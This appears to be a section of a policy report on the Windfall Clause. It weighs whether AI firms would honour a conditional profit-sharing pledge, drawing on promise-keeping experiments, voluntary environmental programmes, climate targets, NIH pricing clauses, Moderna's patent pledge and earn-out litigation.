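Some experiments test the kind of promise that an assurance contract relies on. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put 195 people into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a common project. Each contribution paid 6 points to every member of the group, so a contributor lost 4 points while the other four players gained 24 between them. Each player ended the round with 30 points if everyone contributed and 10 if nobody did.

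In some groups, players could only contribute or refuse. In the others, a player could also offer to contribute if at least one, two, three or four others did. A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everybody's conditions, and collected their points. If all five players made their offers conditional on four others contributing, all five contributed. A player who then withdrew would cancel everyone else's contributions too and finish with 10 points instead of 30, so nobody had a reason to withdraw.

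Over the last ten rounds, players contributed 93% of the time with conditional offers and 60% without them. Reischmann also ran a harder version, in which each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project and only that player knew whether they would gain. Players who stood to gain contributed 81% of the time with conditional offers and 53% without. The published study, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), reported the same advantage. In a later experiment, *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, players could offer any amount on condition that the group's total reached a level they chose. When they knew what the project was worth to everyone, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no other outcome would have made someone better off without making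 someone else worse off.

This is encouraging for a pledge that binds AI firms only if their rivals also sign, but conditions made little difference to contributions in the early rounds and raised them only as groups gained experience. Firms would probably sign a windfall agreement only once, but they might get some of the same practice by exchanging nonbinding drafts that show what each firm is asking for.

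The computer also removed the hardest part of the problem by taking the points once the conditions were met, so nobody could watch the others contribute and then refuse. An AI firm that won the race would have that opportunity. The experiments therefore support conditional offers as a way to get firms to sign, but they don't test whether the winner would pay.

### From a person's promise to a company's

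The largest prize in any of the giving experiments was a restaurant voucher worth about £30. Participants who broke a promise kept only a few pounds or dollars, while a winning firm would gain far more by breaking its pledge. The winners in Kellner and colleagues' study also won by luck. A firm's owners will believe they earned their winnings, and may be less willing to share them.

A company's promise might in one respect be easier to keep than an individual's, because directors give away other people's money and little of their own. But shareholders can replace them. A windfall could also arrive decades later, when none of the directors who signed are still on the board. Whether their successors would feel bound depends on why people keep promises.

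*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied a game in which players could send messages before one of them decided whether to trust another. Promises increased cooperation, and the pattern fitted the idea that people feel guilty about letting down someone who is counting on them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure to test whether players had been worried about what an outsider would think of them. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, which suggests that the motive was internal.

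If people keep promises because of this kind of guilt, new directors might feel it too, since they would be disappointing people who expected the money. The guilt would be weaker if few people expected the money. This is a problem for a pledge to the whole world, because most people may never have heard of it, and it gives firms another reason to publicise their promises.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because of what others expect or simply because they prefer to keep their own word. After players had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave some of them a new partner, who might have received a promise from somebody else. The new partners expected as much as the original ones, so players should have treated both equally well if expectations were what mattered. Instead, players were more cooperative towards partners to whom they had made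 a promise themselves, and a stranger's promise had little effect on them.

A new director, like Vanberg's switched players, faces people who hold a promise that somebody else made. Vanberg's experiment is therefore the most direct experimental evidence that a change of board could break the psychological link. But strangers in a laboratory have no duty to honour each other's promises, whereas a director acts for the company that made the promise and accepts the seat knowing what it owes. Other experiments have also found that expectations matter, so guilt about disappointing others may still partly explain why people keep promises.

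A company could try to renew the link by having each new director make the promise personally. The wording would probably matter. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise or no message at all, and found the ready-made promise much less effective than messages players wrote themselves. A standard form in a director's joining papers might therefore achieve little, and a public statement in the director's own words might do better. Neither would bind shareholders who bought in after the signing. They promised nothing and could vote for directors who hadn't made the promise either.

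## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Companies have joined thousands of voluntary programmes to cut pollution further than the law requires. Researchers who studied the best-documented ones mostly found small effects or none. These studies follow real companies with substantial costs and changing boards, which the laboratory experiments did not. American factories are especially useful to study because, since 1987, the larger ones have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they have joined a programme.

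### What members would have done anyway

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme to cut national releases of 17 dangerous chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The EPA wrote to the chief executives of about 8,100 companies. Roughly 1,300 companies, which had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions, agreed to take part. They didn't have to accept numerical targets of their own and could drop out without penalty. In return for joining, they got certificates and favourable publicity. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that the EPA's count showed releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

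That total is weak evidence that the programme worked. The baseline year was three years before the programme began, so cuts that firms had already made counted towards the goal. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an article from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, attributes some of the decline to new requirements under the Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

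Another problem is that firms chose whether to join. A company that already planned to replace a toxic solvent could sign up and receive a certificate for doing so. A company with very high emissions might join because it needed the publicity, and might improve quickly because it had never made the cheapest changes. In both cases the members' record would look good even if the programme had no effect.

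The effect of a programme is the difference between what its members did and what the same firms would have done without it. If members cut their releases by 50% and otherwise identical outsiders cut theirs by 45%, the programme accounts for five percentage points of the members' cut. Outsiders are never identical to members, so researchers adjust for size, industry and past emissions, or look for something that led firms to join but did not otherwise affect their pollution.

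Researchers who made these adjustments for 33/50 disagreed about the result. Khanna and Damon (1999, *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Joining also lowered the companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. Vidovic and Khanna (2007, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*) studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups up to 1995 and concluded that emissions had fallen because of a trend independent of the programme.

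Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 programme. Commitments made by individual plants were not associated with any reduction in their releases. The comparison removes many differences between companies, but it could miss a real effect if head offices ordered every plant to cut pollution. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), which also used plant-level data, was more favourable, finding that releases fell significantly faster at plants that took part. The difference was smaller when the analysis used the parent company's participation instead.

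More than twenty years after the programme began, economists still disagreed about whether it had worked, even though they had access to a public register. Outsiders usually have much less information about a voluntary promise.

### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to a joint pledge by AI firms, because competitors created it to protect their shared reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities.

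The codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify emissions levels. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

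King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity because the register covers substances as different as chlorine gas and food colouring. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than expected.

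After joining Responsible Care, firms improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. But that estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. Responsible Care probably did not speed up its members' progress, but it is less certain that it slowed them down.

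Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, membership relieved firms of the pressure that was making others cut their emissions.

Responsible Care attracted firms with a lot to hide, or at least a lot to fear from bad publicity, just as the Windfall Clause appeals most to firms that don't expect to pay.

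Responsible Care seems to have done more to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of firm that joined, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which made firms more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

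One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion harms the firm's own workers and plant, whereas other people bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A firm will therefore follow good advice about accidents out of self-interest. A promise to give away profits is more like a promise to cut pollution, since the benefits go to outsiders.

The programme also protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. The founders had wanted this protection, and they achieved it even though members' emissions did not fall any faster.

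### What checks and sanctions added

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain independent certification, which provides a good test of whether outside checks are enough to make a voluntary promise work. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

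An auditor can only check what the rules require, so if they ask for a waste-reduction plan but set no limit on waste, a heavily polluting plant with a good plan will pass. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes need both impartial evaluation and some power to discipline members, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation. Certifiers had no such power over chemical companies.

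The American nuclear industry's voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had a regulator behind it. King and Lenox draw on a study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect for itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and its presence meant that a company could not safely ignore the institute's advice.

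The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a careless rival. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete intensely. Rees's evidence is a case study, so it is hard to separate the institute's contribution from the commission's.

Denmark's energy agreements included a penalty for non-compliance, and researchers have measured their results. From 1996, energy-intensive firms could recover almost all of a new carbon tax if they signed an agreement with the government. They had to complete a verified energy audit and, within three years, make every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. A firm that failed had to repay the whole rebate. The table compares these agreements with three weaker arrangements, using findings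 collected by Resources for the Future.

| Programme | What a firm stood to gain or lose | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danish energy agreements | A tax rebate, repayable in full | Cuts of 2–8% |
| Climate Wise, an EPA energy programme | Free technical advice | None detectable after two years |
| German industry's climate declaration | No incentive or threat at first | Cement makers improved no faster than in the previous two decades |
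| 33/50 | Publicity, with no penalty | Cuts of up to 28%, though studies disagree |

Among the energy programmes, those with stronger incentives had slightly larger effects. Incentives did more to increase the number of firms that joined. The 33/50 programme had the largest estimated effect despite having no penalty. Resources for the Future suggests that the type of pollution explains this. Toxic chemicals can harm people who live near a plant, who may complain, while the damage from carbon dioxide is spread across the world. Firms also already had a reason to save energy, because they pay for it. A windfall pledge resembles the carbon promises because its beneficiaries are scattered across the world, and few of them would know what they were owed.

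German industry also shows how companies can keep a promise without changing their behaviour. In 1995 it offered to cut fuel use by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. The targets were apparently not very ambitious, and it had fulfilled most of its commitments five years early.

In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer sum up the evidence from seven programmes and estimate that the programmes reduced pollution by "probably, not more than five percent" compared with a credible baseline. They consider this reduction worthwhile, particularly while a law is years away or lacks political support. But they found no solid evidence that voluntary action produces fundamental change, and sharing a windfall would be a fundamental change in how a company uses its profits.

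### Volunteering to avoid a law

O'Keefe and colleagues expect protection from heavier taxation to be one of the main benefits of signing the Windfall Clause. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) explains how a voluntary promise could provide this kind of protection. In its model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for stricter rules. If they campaign, firms lobby against them and the government settles on a policy.

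Suppose, as a simplified example, that a law would cut pollution by 50 tonnes, each tonne is worth $1 million to local residents, and a campaign for the law would cost them $20 million. They would gain $30 million overall, so they campaign. Now suppose the firms voluntarily cut 31 tonnes. The law would add only 19 tonnes, worth less than the cost of the campaign, so the residents don't campaign. They are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned, and the firms have avoided the last 19 tonnes of cuts.

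The firms' best choice depends on how expensive it is for the residents to organise. If the campaign would cost $60 million, the residents will never start one and the firms needn't do anything. If it would cost only $2 million, the firms would have to cut at least 48 tonnes to prevent it, and they may prefer to risk a law. Voluntary action is therefore most likely when the threat of a law is serious but expensive to carry out.

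Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states from 1987 to 1992, when the national total fell by 40%. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and allowed for the possibility that pollution makes people join them. States with more members per resident had lower releases. This fits the theory, although conservation groups can also sue companies or embarrass them in the press, so the threat of a new law may not have been the reason.

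Evidence on who joined programmes also supports the theory. Vidovic and Khanna cite studies in which plants that had faced more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join 33/50. The EPA insisted that membership was "enforcement neutral", but Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms joined expecting lighter enforcement. In Germany, industry tightened its climate targets after the government applied pressure. However, one study cited by Vidovic and Khanna found that plants were less likely to join 33/50 in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large conservation group. Companies there may have feared that activists would accuse them of a publicity stunt. The threat of regulation does seem to make firms volunteer, but whether joining a programme makes them pollute less is a separate question.

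In the model, residents do at least as well when firms volunteer as when they fight for a law. This result depends on Maxwell and colleagues' assumption that voluntary cuts are binding once made, which a windfall pledge does not meet. A cut might be binding because the firm has built cleaner equipment into its factory, or sold an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it harvests a forest. Residents can see what they are getting before they decide not to campaign.

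A firm that promises to share future profits has nothing comparable to show. Suppose the firms in the example only promised to cut 31 tonnes later, and the residents thought there was a 50% chance that they would. The promise would be worth $15.5 million to the residents, about half what they would gain by campaigning now. They could safely wait if a later campaign would cost the same. But a firm that had earned a windfall could spend far more on lobbying than it can now, so a later campaign might be hopeless and the public could lose a good deal by waiting. A legislature could avoid this by passing a tax now that applies only above a very high level of profit. Like the pledge, the tax would bind only if a firm earned a windfall, but it would not require that firm's consent.

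Maxwell and colleagues also argue that competition law should let firms coordinate their voluntary cuts, because firms can head off regulation in more situations when they act together. King and Lenox note that competition rules often limit the penalties a trade association can impose on its members. Rival AI firms that tried to enforce a shared pledge on each other could face the same limits.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

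Corporate climate targets resemble a windfall pledge more closely, because a company announces them years before anyone can tell whether it has met them. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies worldwide with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Together they produced about 5% of global emissions. The data came from CDP, which collects environmental information from companies through annual questionnaires. Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets before reporting an outcome.

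In 2017, Finnair, Finland's national airline, said it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline did not mention this goal in its financial statements for 2020, but announced two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a tougher one, and on average they cut emissions about as much as companies that met theirs. But among the dropped targets whose outcomes Jiang and colleagues could work out from disclosed emissions, 63% would have been missed. If the same proportion held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have missed theirs, more than three times the number that reported a miss. The pandemic explains little of this, since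 only 15% of the dropped targets disappeared in 2020.

The 61% success rate may also be too high. The study counted a company as successful even if it met one target and dropped another, and it left out companies that had stopped answering the questionnaire. Meeting a target also does not show that the target made a difference, just as the overall fall in toxic releases did not prove that 33/50 worked.

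Companies that missed their targets suffered almost no visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures to study, they could have overlooked a small penalty, but few people knew about the failures. Of the 78 sustainability reports they found from these companies, 26 acknowledged the missed target. The press covered three cases, and in all three the company had disclosed the failure itself.

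Two of those companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, appeared in headlines about their missed targets. Their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over the following two weeks. Two cases prove very little, but they suggest that investors may react to news of a broken promise and that a company does better to say nothing. Consistent with this, 34% of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure dropped their targets without reporting an outcome, compared with 22% elsewhere. Companies may be more inclined to drop a target quietly where admitting failure would hurt them more.

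Media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly after companies announced their 2020 goals, although share prices did not respond. Jiang and colleagues call this early credit without a later penalty a possible "free lunch". They also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because these companies had noticed that nobody was checking.

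O'Keefe and colleagues thought that firms signing the Windfall Clause would earn goodwill only if people believed they would pay. The climate evidence suggests that rating agencies and journalists may give credit for the announcement alone. If so, a firm would have more reason to sign, but its signature would be weaker evidence that it meant to keep the promise.

### Promises without a date

Members of Responsible Care had to act as soon as they joined, 33/50 ran for four years, and the climate targets had deadlines known in advance. A duty triggered by success might not take effect for decades, if ever, so these studies are only a partial guide to how a firm would treat it.

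A promise is harder to monitor while it is dormant. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed or dropped their targets had often been behind schedule years earlier, but nobody can measure whether a firm is on schedule to share profits it hasn't earned. If only one company ever earns a windfall, there will also be no similar firms to compare it with. Staff, journalists and campaigners may have moved on to other subjects by the time the pledge takes effect.

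In other respects a windfall pledge should be easier to enforce than a climate target. A company that earned 1% of world output would attract so much attention that it could hardly drop the promise as quietly as Finnair dropped its goal. It would also have the money. FedEx blamed part of its failure on a shortage of sustainable aviation fuel, but a firm that owes a fixed share of its profits can't claim that payment is technically impossible.

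The small early payments in the Windfall Clause would give outsiders something to check each year, but only once an AI firm was making very large profits. Until then, a firm could comply for years without paying anything, and outsiders could not tell it from a firm that had forgotten its promise.

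## Promises in other industries that fell due on success

Companies and wealthy people in other fields have made promises that would cost them little unless something succeeded, and in some cases it did. The examples come from drug pricing, vaccine patents, technical standards, takeovers and personal fortunes. Most are closer to a windfall pledge than pollution targets are, because success itself made the promise expensive to keep.

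### A fair price for drugs nobody had invented yet

The AIDS drug AZT went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had helped develop it, and the price caused concern in Congress and among the public. In 1989 NIH began asking its industrial partners for a promise about prices, which applied when it gave a company an exclusive licence to an invention from either joint research or NIH's own laboratories. NIH wanted "a reasonable relationship" between the product's price, the public money invested in it and the public's health needs, and it could ask the company for evidence.

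The duty was unlikely to apply, since most joint research produced knowledge but no product. When NIH announced in April 1995 that it was removing the clause, it counted six products from joint agreements since 1986, none of them under an exclusive licence. The newsletter BioWorld reported during a review of the policy that NIH had signed 206 agreements and had never enforced the clause.

The two main trade associations opposed the clause anyway, and NIH scientists reported that some firms were reluctant to sign agreements or even to share research materials. This counts against the idea that firms will readily accept a duty because it will probably never apply. Like start-ups, drug companies depend on rare successes, so a limit on those successes matters to their investors. The clause also gave no formula, so a company couldn't work out its expected cost. Under NIH's model licence, a company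 could make a "reasonable profit" and the government could not dictate prices, but the licence didn't specify what would happen if NIH thought a price was too high. A firm considering the Windfall Clause can at least look up what it would owe.

Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, said that the clause had driven companies away from useful collaborations without benefiting the public. Critics of price conditions often cite how the number of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) changed afterwards. The table uses annual counts from Love (2021), *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, a briefing note for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International.

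| Fiscal years | Standard agreements a year | Materials agreements a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, when the clause began | 42 | None | 42 |
| 1990–1994 | 32 | None | 32 |
| 1995, when NIH dropped it | 32 | None | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1996–2000 | 40 | 85 | 125 |

The average total almost quadrupled between the early and late 1990s, but most of the rise came from "materials" agreements, a category that NIH introduced in 1996. Love argues that the category was a new label for an older kind of contract, under which laboratories exchange research materials, and that only the standard agreements are comparable over time.

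Standard agreements rose by about a quarter, from 32 a year to 40. NIH's budget grew by about 56% between the same two periods, so standard agreements per dollar fell by about a fifth. Companies also had more money to spend on research. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Reasonable Pricing Clauses* (2023) reports that an index of biotechnology shares rose by 374% from 1995 to 2000. In 2006 and 2007, long after NIH dropped the clause, it signed only 22 and 23 standard agreements.

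Love's comparison could still miss an effect. NIH's scientists had complained that the clause made it harder to obtain research materials, so some of the new materials agreements may record exchanges that the clause had prevented. The counts don't distinguish these from exchanges that would have happened under another name. The clause probably discouraged some partners, but the figures do not support the claim that removing it quadrupled collaboration.

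Bristol-Myers Squibb signed an agreement with NIH in January 1991 to jointly develop Taxol, which by 2001 was the best-selling cancer drug in history. According to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2003), an investigation for the US Senate, NIH had a weak negotiating position because it had no patent on the compound and so couldn't offer an exclusive licence to sell it. Reviewers had also scored Bristol-Myers Squibb far above the other three applicants. NIH settled for a milder promise that the company would take the public investment and health needs into account when it set a fair market price. The company did not have to provide evidence that it had done so.

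Bristol-Myers Squibb sold more than $9 billion of Taxol from 1993 to 2002. NIH had run or funded five of the six studies in the company's first application to sell the drug, and estimated that it spent $183 million on related research up to 1997. The company said it had spent $1 billion. In 1996 they agreed on a 0.5% royalty for some later NIH inventions, which brought NIH $35 million. At the time of the original deal, NIH's model agreement had a suggested ceiling of 5% to 8%. A 5% royalty would have brought in about $350 million, although the company said these inventions had not contributed to its success.

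It is unclear whether the price of the cancer drug Taxol was fair. In late 2002 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid 6.6 times as much for Taxol as federal programmes that bought it directly, compared with an average of 3.0 times as much for other widely used cancer drugs. NIH told investigators it had judged the price reasonable, but GAO could not evaluate the basis for this judgement.

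Only NIH could have enforced the promise, and it was reluctant to. Its advisers thought policing prices would conflict with its research mission, and it needed companies to keep signing agreements. NIH did put some pressure on the price of Taxol by working with a different company on a competing drug, Taxotere, which regulators approved in 1996.

### Moderna's promise not to sue

On 8 October 2020, the American biotechnology company Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. Regulators in Europe and the United States had not yet approved a COVID-19 vaccine, and Moderna had not yet developed a commercial product. The pledge applied immediately, but it would cost Moderna a lot only if vaccines worked and rivals sold large quantities of vaccine that used Moderna's technology.

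Pfizer and BioNTech had planned to make up to 1.3 billion doses of their Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. Like Moderna's, it used messenger RNA, genetic instructions that tell cells to make a viral protein. On 7 March 2022 Moderna narrowed its pledge. It promised never to enforce its patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. Elsewhere, it expected other companies to respect its patents and offered them licences on commercial terms. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told the *Wall Street Journal* that once there was plenty of vaccine he saw no reason "why we should not get rewarded for the things we invented".

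Moderna began suing Pfizer and BioNTech that August. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) lists cases in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Ireland and Belgium. The World Health Organization did not declare the global emergency over until May 2023. *No Take-Backs* (Contreras, 2022) called the change a cynical attempt to take back a public promise and argued that it should fail.

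In England, the High Court accepted much of Pfizer and BioNTech's reading of Moderna's pledge in *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc* (2024). Moderna had argued that the pledge did not cover companies already developing a vaccine, and that the pandemic ended in each country once that country had enough vaccine. Mr Justice Richards rejected both arguments, holding that the pledge covered anyone making vaccines against the pandemic and that a pandemic is a worldwide problem that can't end one country at a time. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had Moderna's consent to use the patents from the day of the pledge.

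But Moderna could withdraw its consent at any time, and the judge held that it had done so in March 2022. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge had created a contract under Massachusetts law. The judge found that Moderna had made no offer and that its rivals had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. Pfizer and BioNTech had started work on their vaccine before the pledge and conceded that they had not relied on it.

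The small print in Moderna's announcement also weakened Pfizer and BioNTech's case. The announcement ended with a standard paragraph that protects American companies from lawsuits by investors when their forecasts turn out wrong, and which described the forward-looking statements above it as "neither promises nor guarantees". Pfizer and BioNTech said this concerned only investors, but the judge thought any reasonable reader would conclude that Moderna might change its mind. A manufacturer that wanted certainty could have asked for a contract, and the pledge suggested that Moderna would agree to one.

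The withdrawal took effect at once because Moderna had no contract and so no duty to give notice. A pledge that bound Moderna until the global emergency ended would have protected its rivals for another 14 months, but instead they faced claims for that period. In a separate case, an English court found one of Moderna's two patents valid and infringed, and the Court of Appeal agreed in August 2025 that it was valid, according to Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025). A court in Düsseldorf, Germany, ordered the rivals to disclose their profits and pay damages, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*.

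Moderna did keep part of its promise. It has sought damages only for sales after 8 March 2022, so its rivals had 17 months of protection, during which much of the world received its first vaccines. It also made the promise permanent for poorer countries, where it probably had the least to gain from enforcing its patents.

An AI company that announces a pledge after going public will probably attach a similar paragraph for investors. The Windfall Clause would avoid this problem because it is a separate contract. Reliance on the pledge would also help. The English judge concluded that Moderna could retract its pledge until somebody had materially changed their position because of it, even under the more favourable American rules on giving up a right. A distributor that had set itself up to receive the money could show such a change, but a rival AI firm that spent more time on safety because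 it trusted the pledge would struggle to prove that this was its reason.

### Patent promises before a standard succeeds

Companies that develop technical standards such as Wi-Fi make a more durable kind of patent promise. While engineers are still choosing between several designs, the owner of a patent on one of them can't charge much. Once millions of devices use that design, manufacturers can't easily switch, and the owner could charge far more than the invention was worth at the start. Standards bodies therefore ask companies to promise in advance to license any essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Companies give up little expected revenue by promising this early, because many standards fail and many patents turn out not to matter.

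The American case *Microsoft v. Motorola* tested a promise to license patents on reasonable terms after the standards that used them had succeeded. In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products that used its Wi-Fi and video patents, including Xbox consoles and computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that this would cost more than $4 billion a year, and sued. In 2013 a judge set a reasonable royalty of about $1.8 million a year. A jury then awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million because Motorola had broken its promise, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

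Motorola made its promise to the standards bodies, not to Microsoft, but the courts let Microsoft sue because the promise was meant to benefit companies that used the standards. Moderna's rivals were also meant to benefit from its patent promise, but they could not show that it was a contract with anybody. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court confirmed in Unwired Planet v Huawei that English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence under a promise like Motorola's.

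The word "reasonable" is as vague in these promises as it was in the NIH clause, but it worked better here for two reasons. The judge could compare Motorola's demand with what other owners charged for similar patents, whereas a new drug may have no close equivalent. And Microsoft could afford to sue, and its bill was large enough to make suing worthwhile. Motorola's promise was also less demanding than an AI firm's windfall pledge would be, because Motorola could still profit from its patents and had to give up only the excess.

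### Paying more for a company if its product succeeds

Buyers and sellers of companies often disagree about how well a new product will do. An earn-out lets them agree on a price by making part of it depend on the result. Suppose the buyer thinks a product has a 20% chance of success and the seller thinks it has a 60% chance. A promise to pay an extra $100 million on success has an expected cost of $20 million to the buyer and an expected value of $60 million to the seller. Promises that depend on an unlikely event are therefore easiest to agree on when the side making the promise is the more sceptical one. AI firms that doubt they will ever earn a windfall may find it similarly easy to agree on a pledge with campaigners who take the possibility seriously.

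Earn-outs are common, especially in medicine. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) found them in 78% of takeovers of biotechnology and drug companies in 2025 and in 24% of takeovers outside the life sciences. The firm represents shareholders who have sold their companies, so it can also see what buyers eventually pay.

| Type of takeover | How often buyers paid anything | Share of the possible money paid |
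|---|---|---|
| Outside life sciences (100 deals closed from 2021 to mid-2024) | 59% of deals | 21% so far |
| Life sciences (nearly 350 deals since 2008) | 22% of the milestones that had come due | 19% of the money that had come due |

Sellers evidently should not count on receiving an earn-out in full, and deals with earn-outs involve large sums. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025) reported that private equity and venture capital funds sold companies for $51.32 billion in such deals in the year to October 2025, the most since at least 2018.

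These figures are a poor measure of whether buyers keep their word, because they combine money that was not owed because the product missed its target with money that the buyer refused to pay. If a milestone had a one-in-five chance of being met, an honest buyer would pay about a fifth of the maximum on average. Some of the money outside the life sciences may also still fall due.

The dispute over Auris Health shows one buyer's conduct more clearly. Auris made surgical robots, and Johnson & Johnson bought it in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. Eight were approvals from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worth $1.35 billion in total, and two were sales targets worth $500 million each. Auris worried that Johnson & Johnson would neglect Auris's robots in favour of Verb, a competing robot that Johnson & Johnson was developing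 with an Alphabet subsidiary.

According to the Supreme Court of Delaware in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), Auris obtained a promise that Johnson & Johnson would put the same effort into the regulatory milestones as it usually gave its own "priority" medical devices. Johnson & Johnson could consider ten listed factors, such as safety and expected profit, but it could not act with the intent to avoid a payment or let the cost of the earn-out influence its business decisions.

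According to Bloomberg Government's *J&J's Earnout Appeal Turns on Gaps in $3 Billion Robot Deal* (2025), the trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson broke its promise "almost immediately". Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, a law firm's summary, explains how. The company made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete with Verb for survival, which took staff and money away from the first milestone. It then merged the two teams, and many Auris employees left. It dropped the plan to win approval for a simple version first and add features later, although the milestones depended on that plan. It also stopped rewarding employees for reaching the milestones. Eventually it halted work on iPlatform, and the robots reached none of the ten milestones.

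Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued Johnson & Johnson and won more than $1 billion in September 2024, but lost part of that award on appeal because of the contract's wording. The largest regulatory payment, $400 million, depended on a quick type of FDA clearance for devices that resemble an existing product. After the takeover, the FDA decided that iPlatform needed a slower review for new kinds of device. The trial judge held that nobody had foreseen this change, so Johnson & Johnson should have pursued the slower route. The Supreme Court disagreed because the FDA had already signalled a change of policy and the contract placed the risk of regulatory changes on the sellers.

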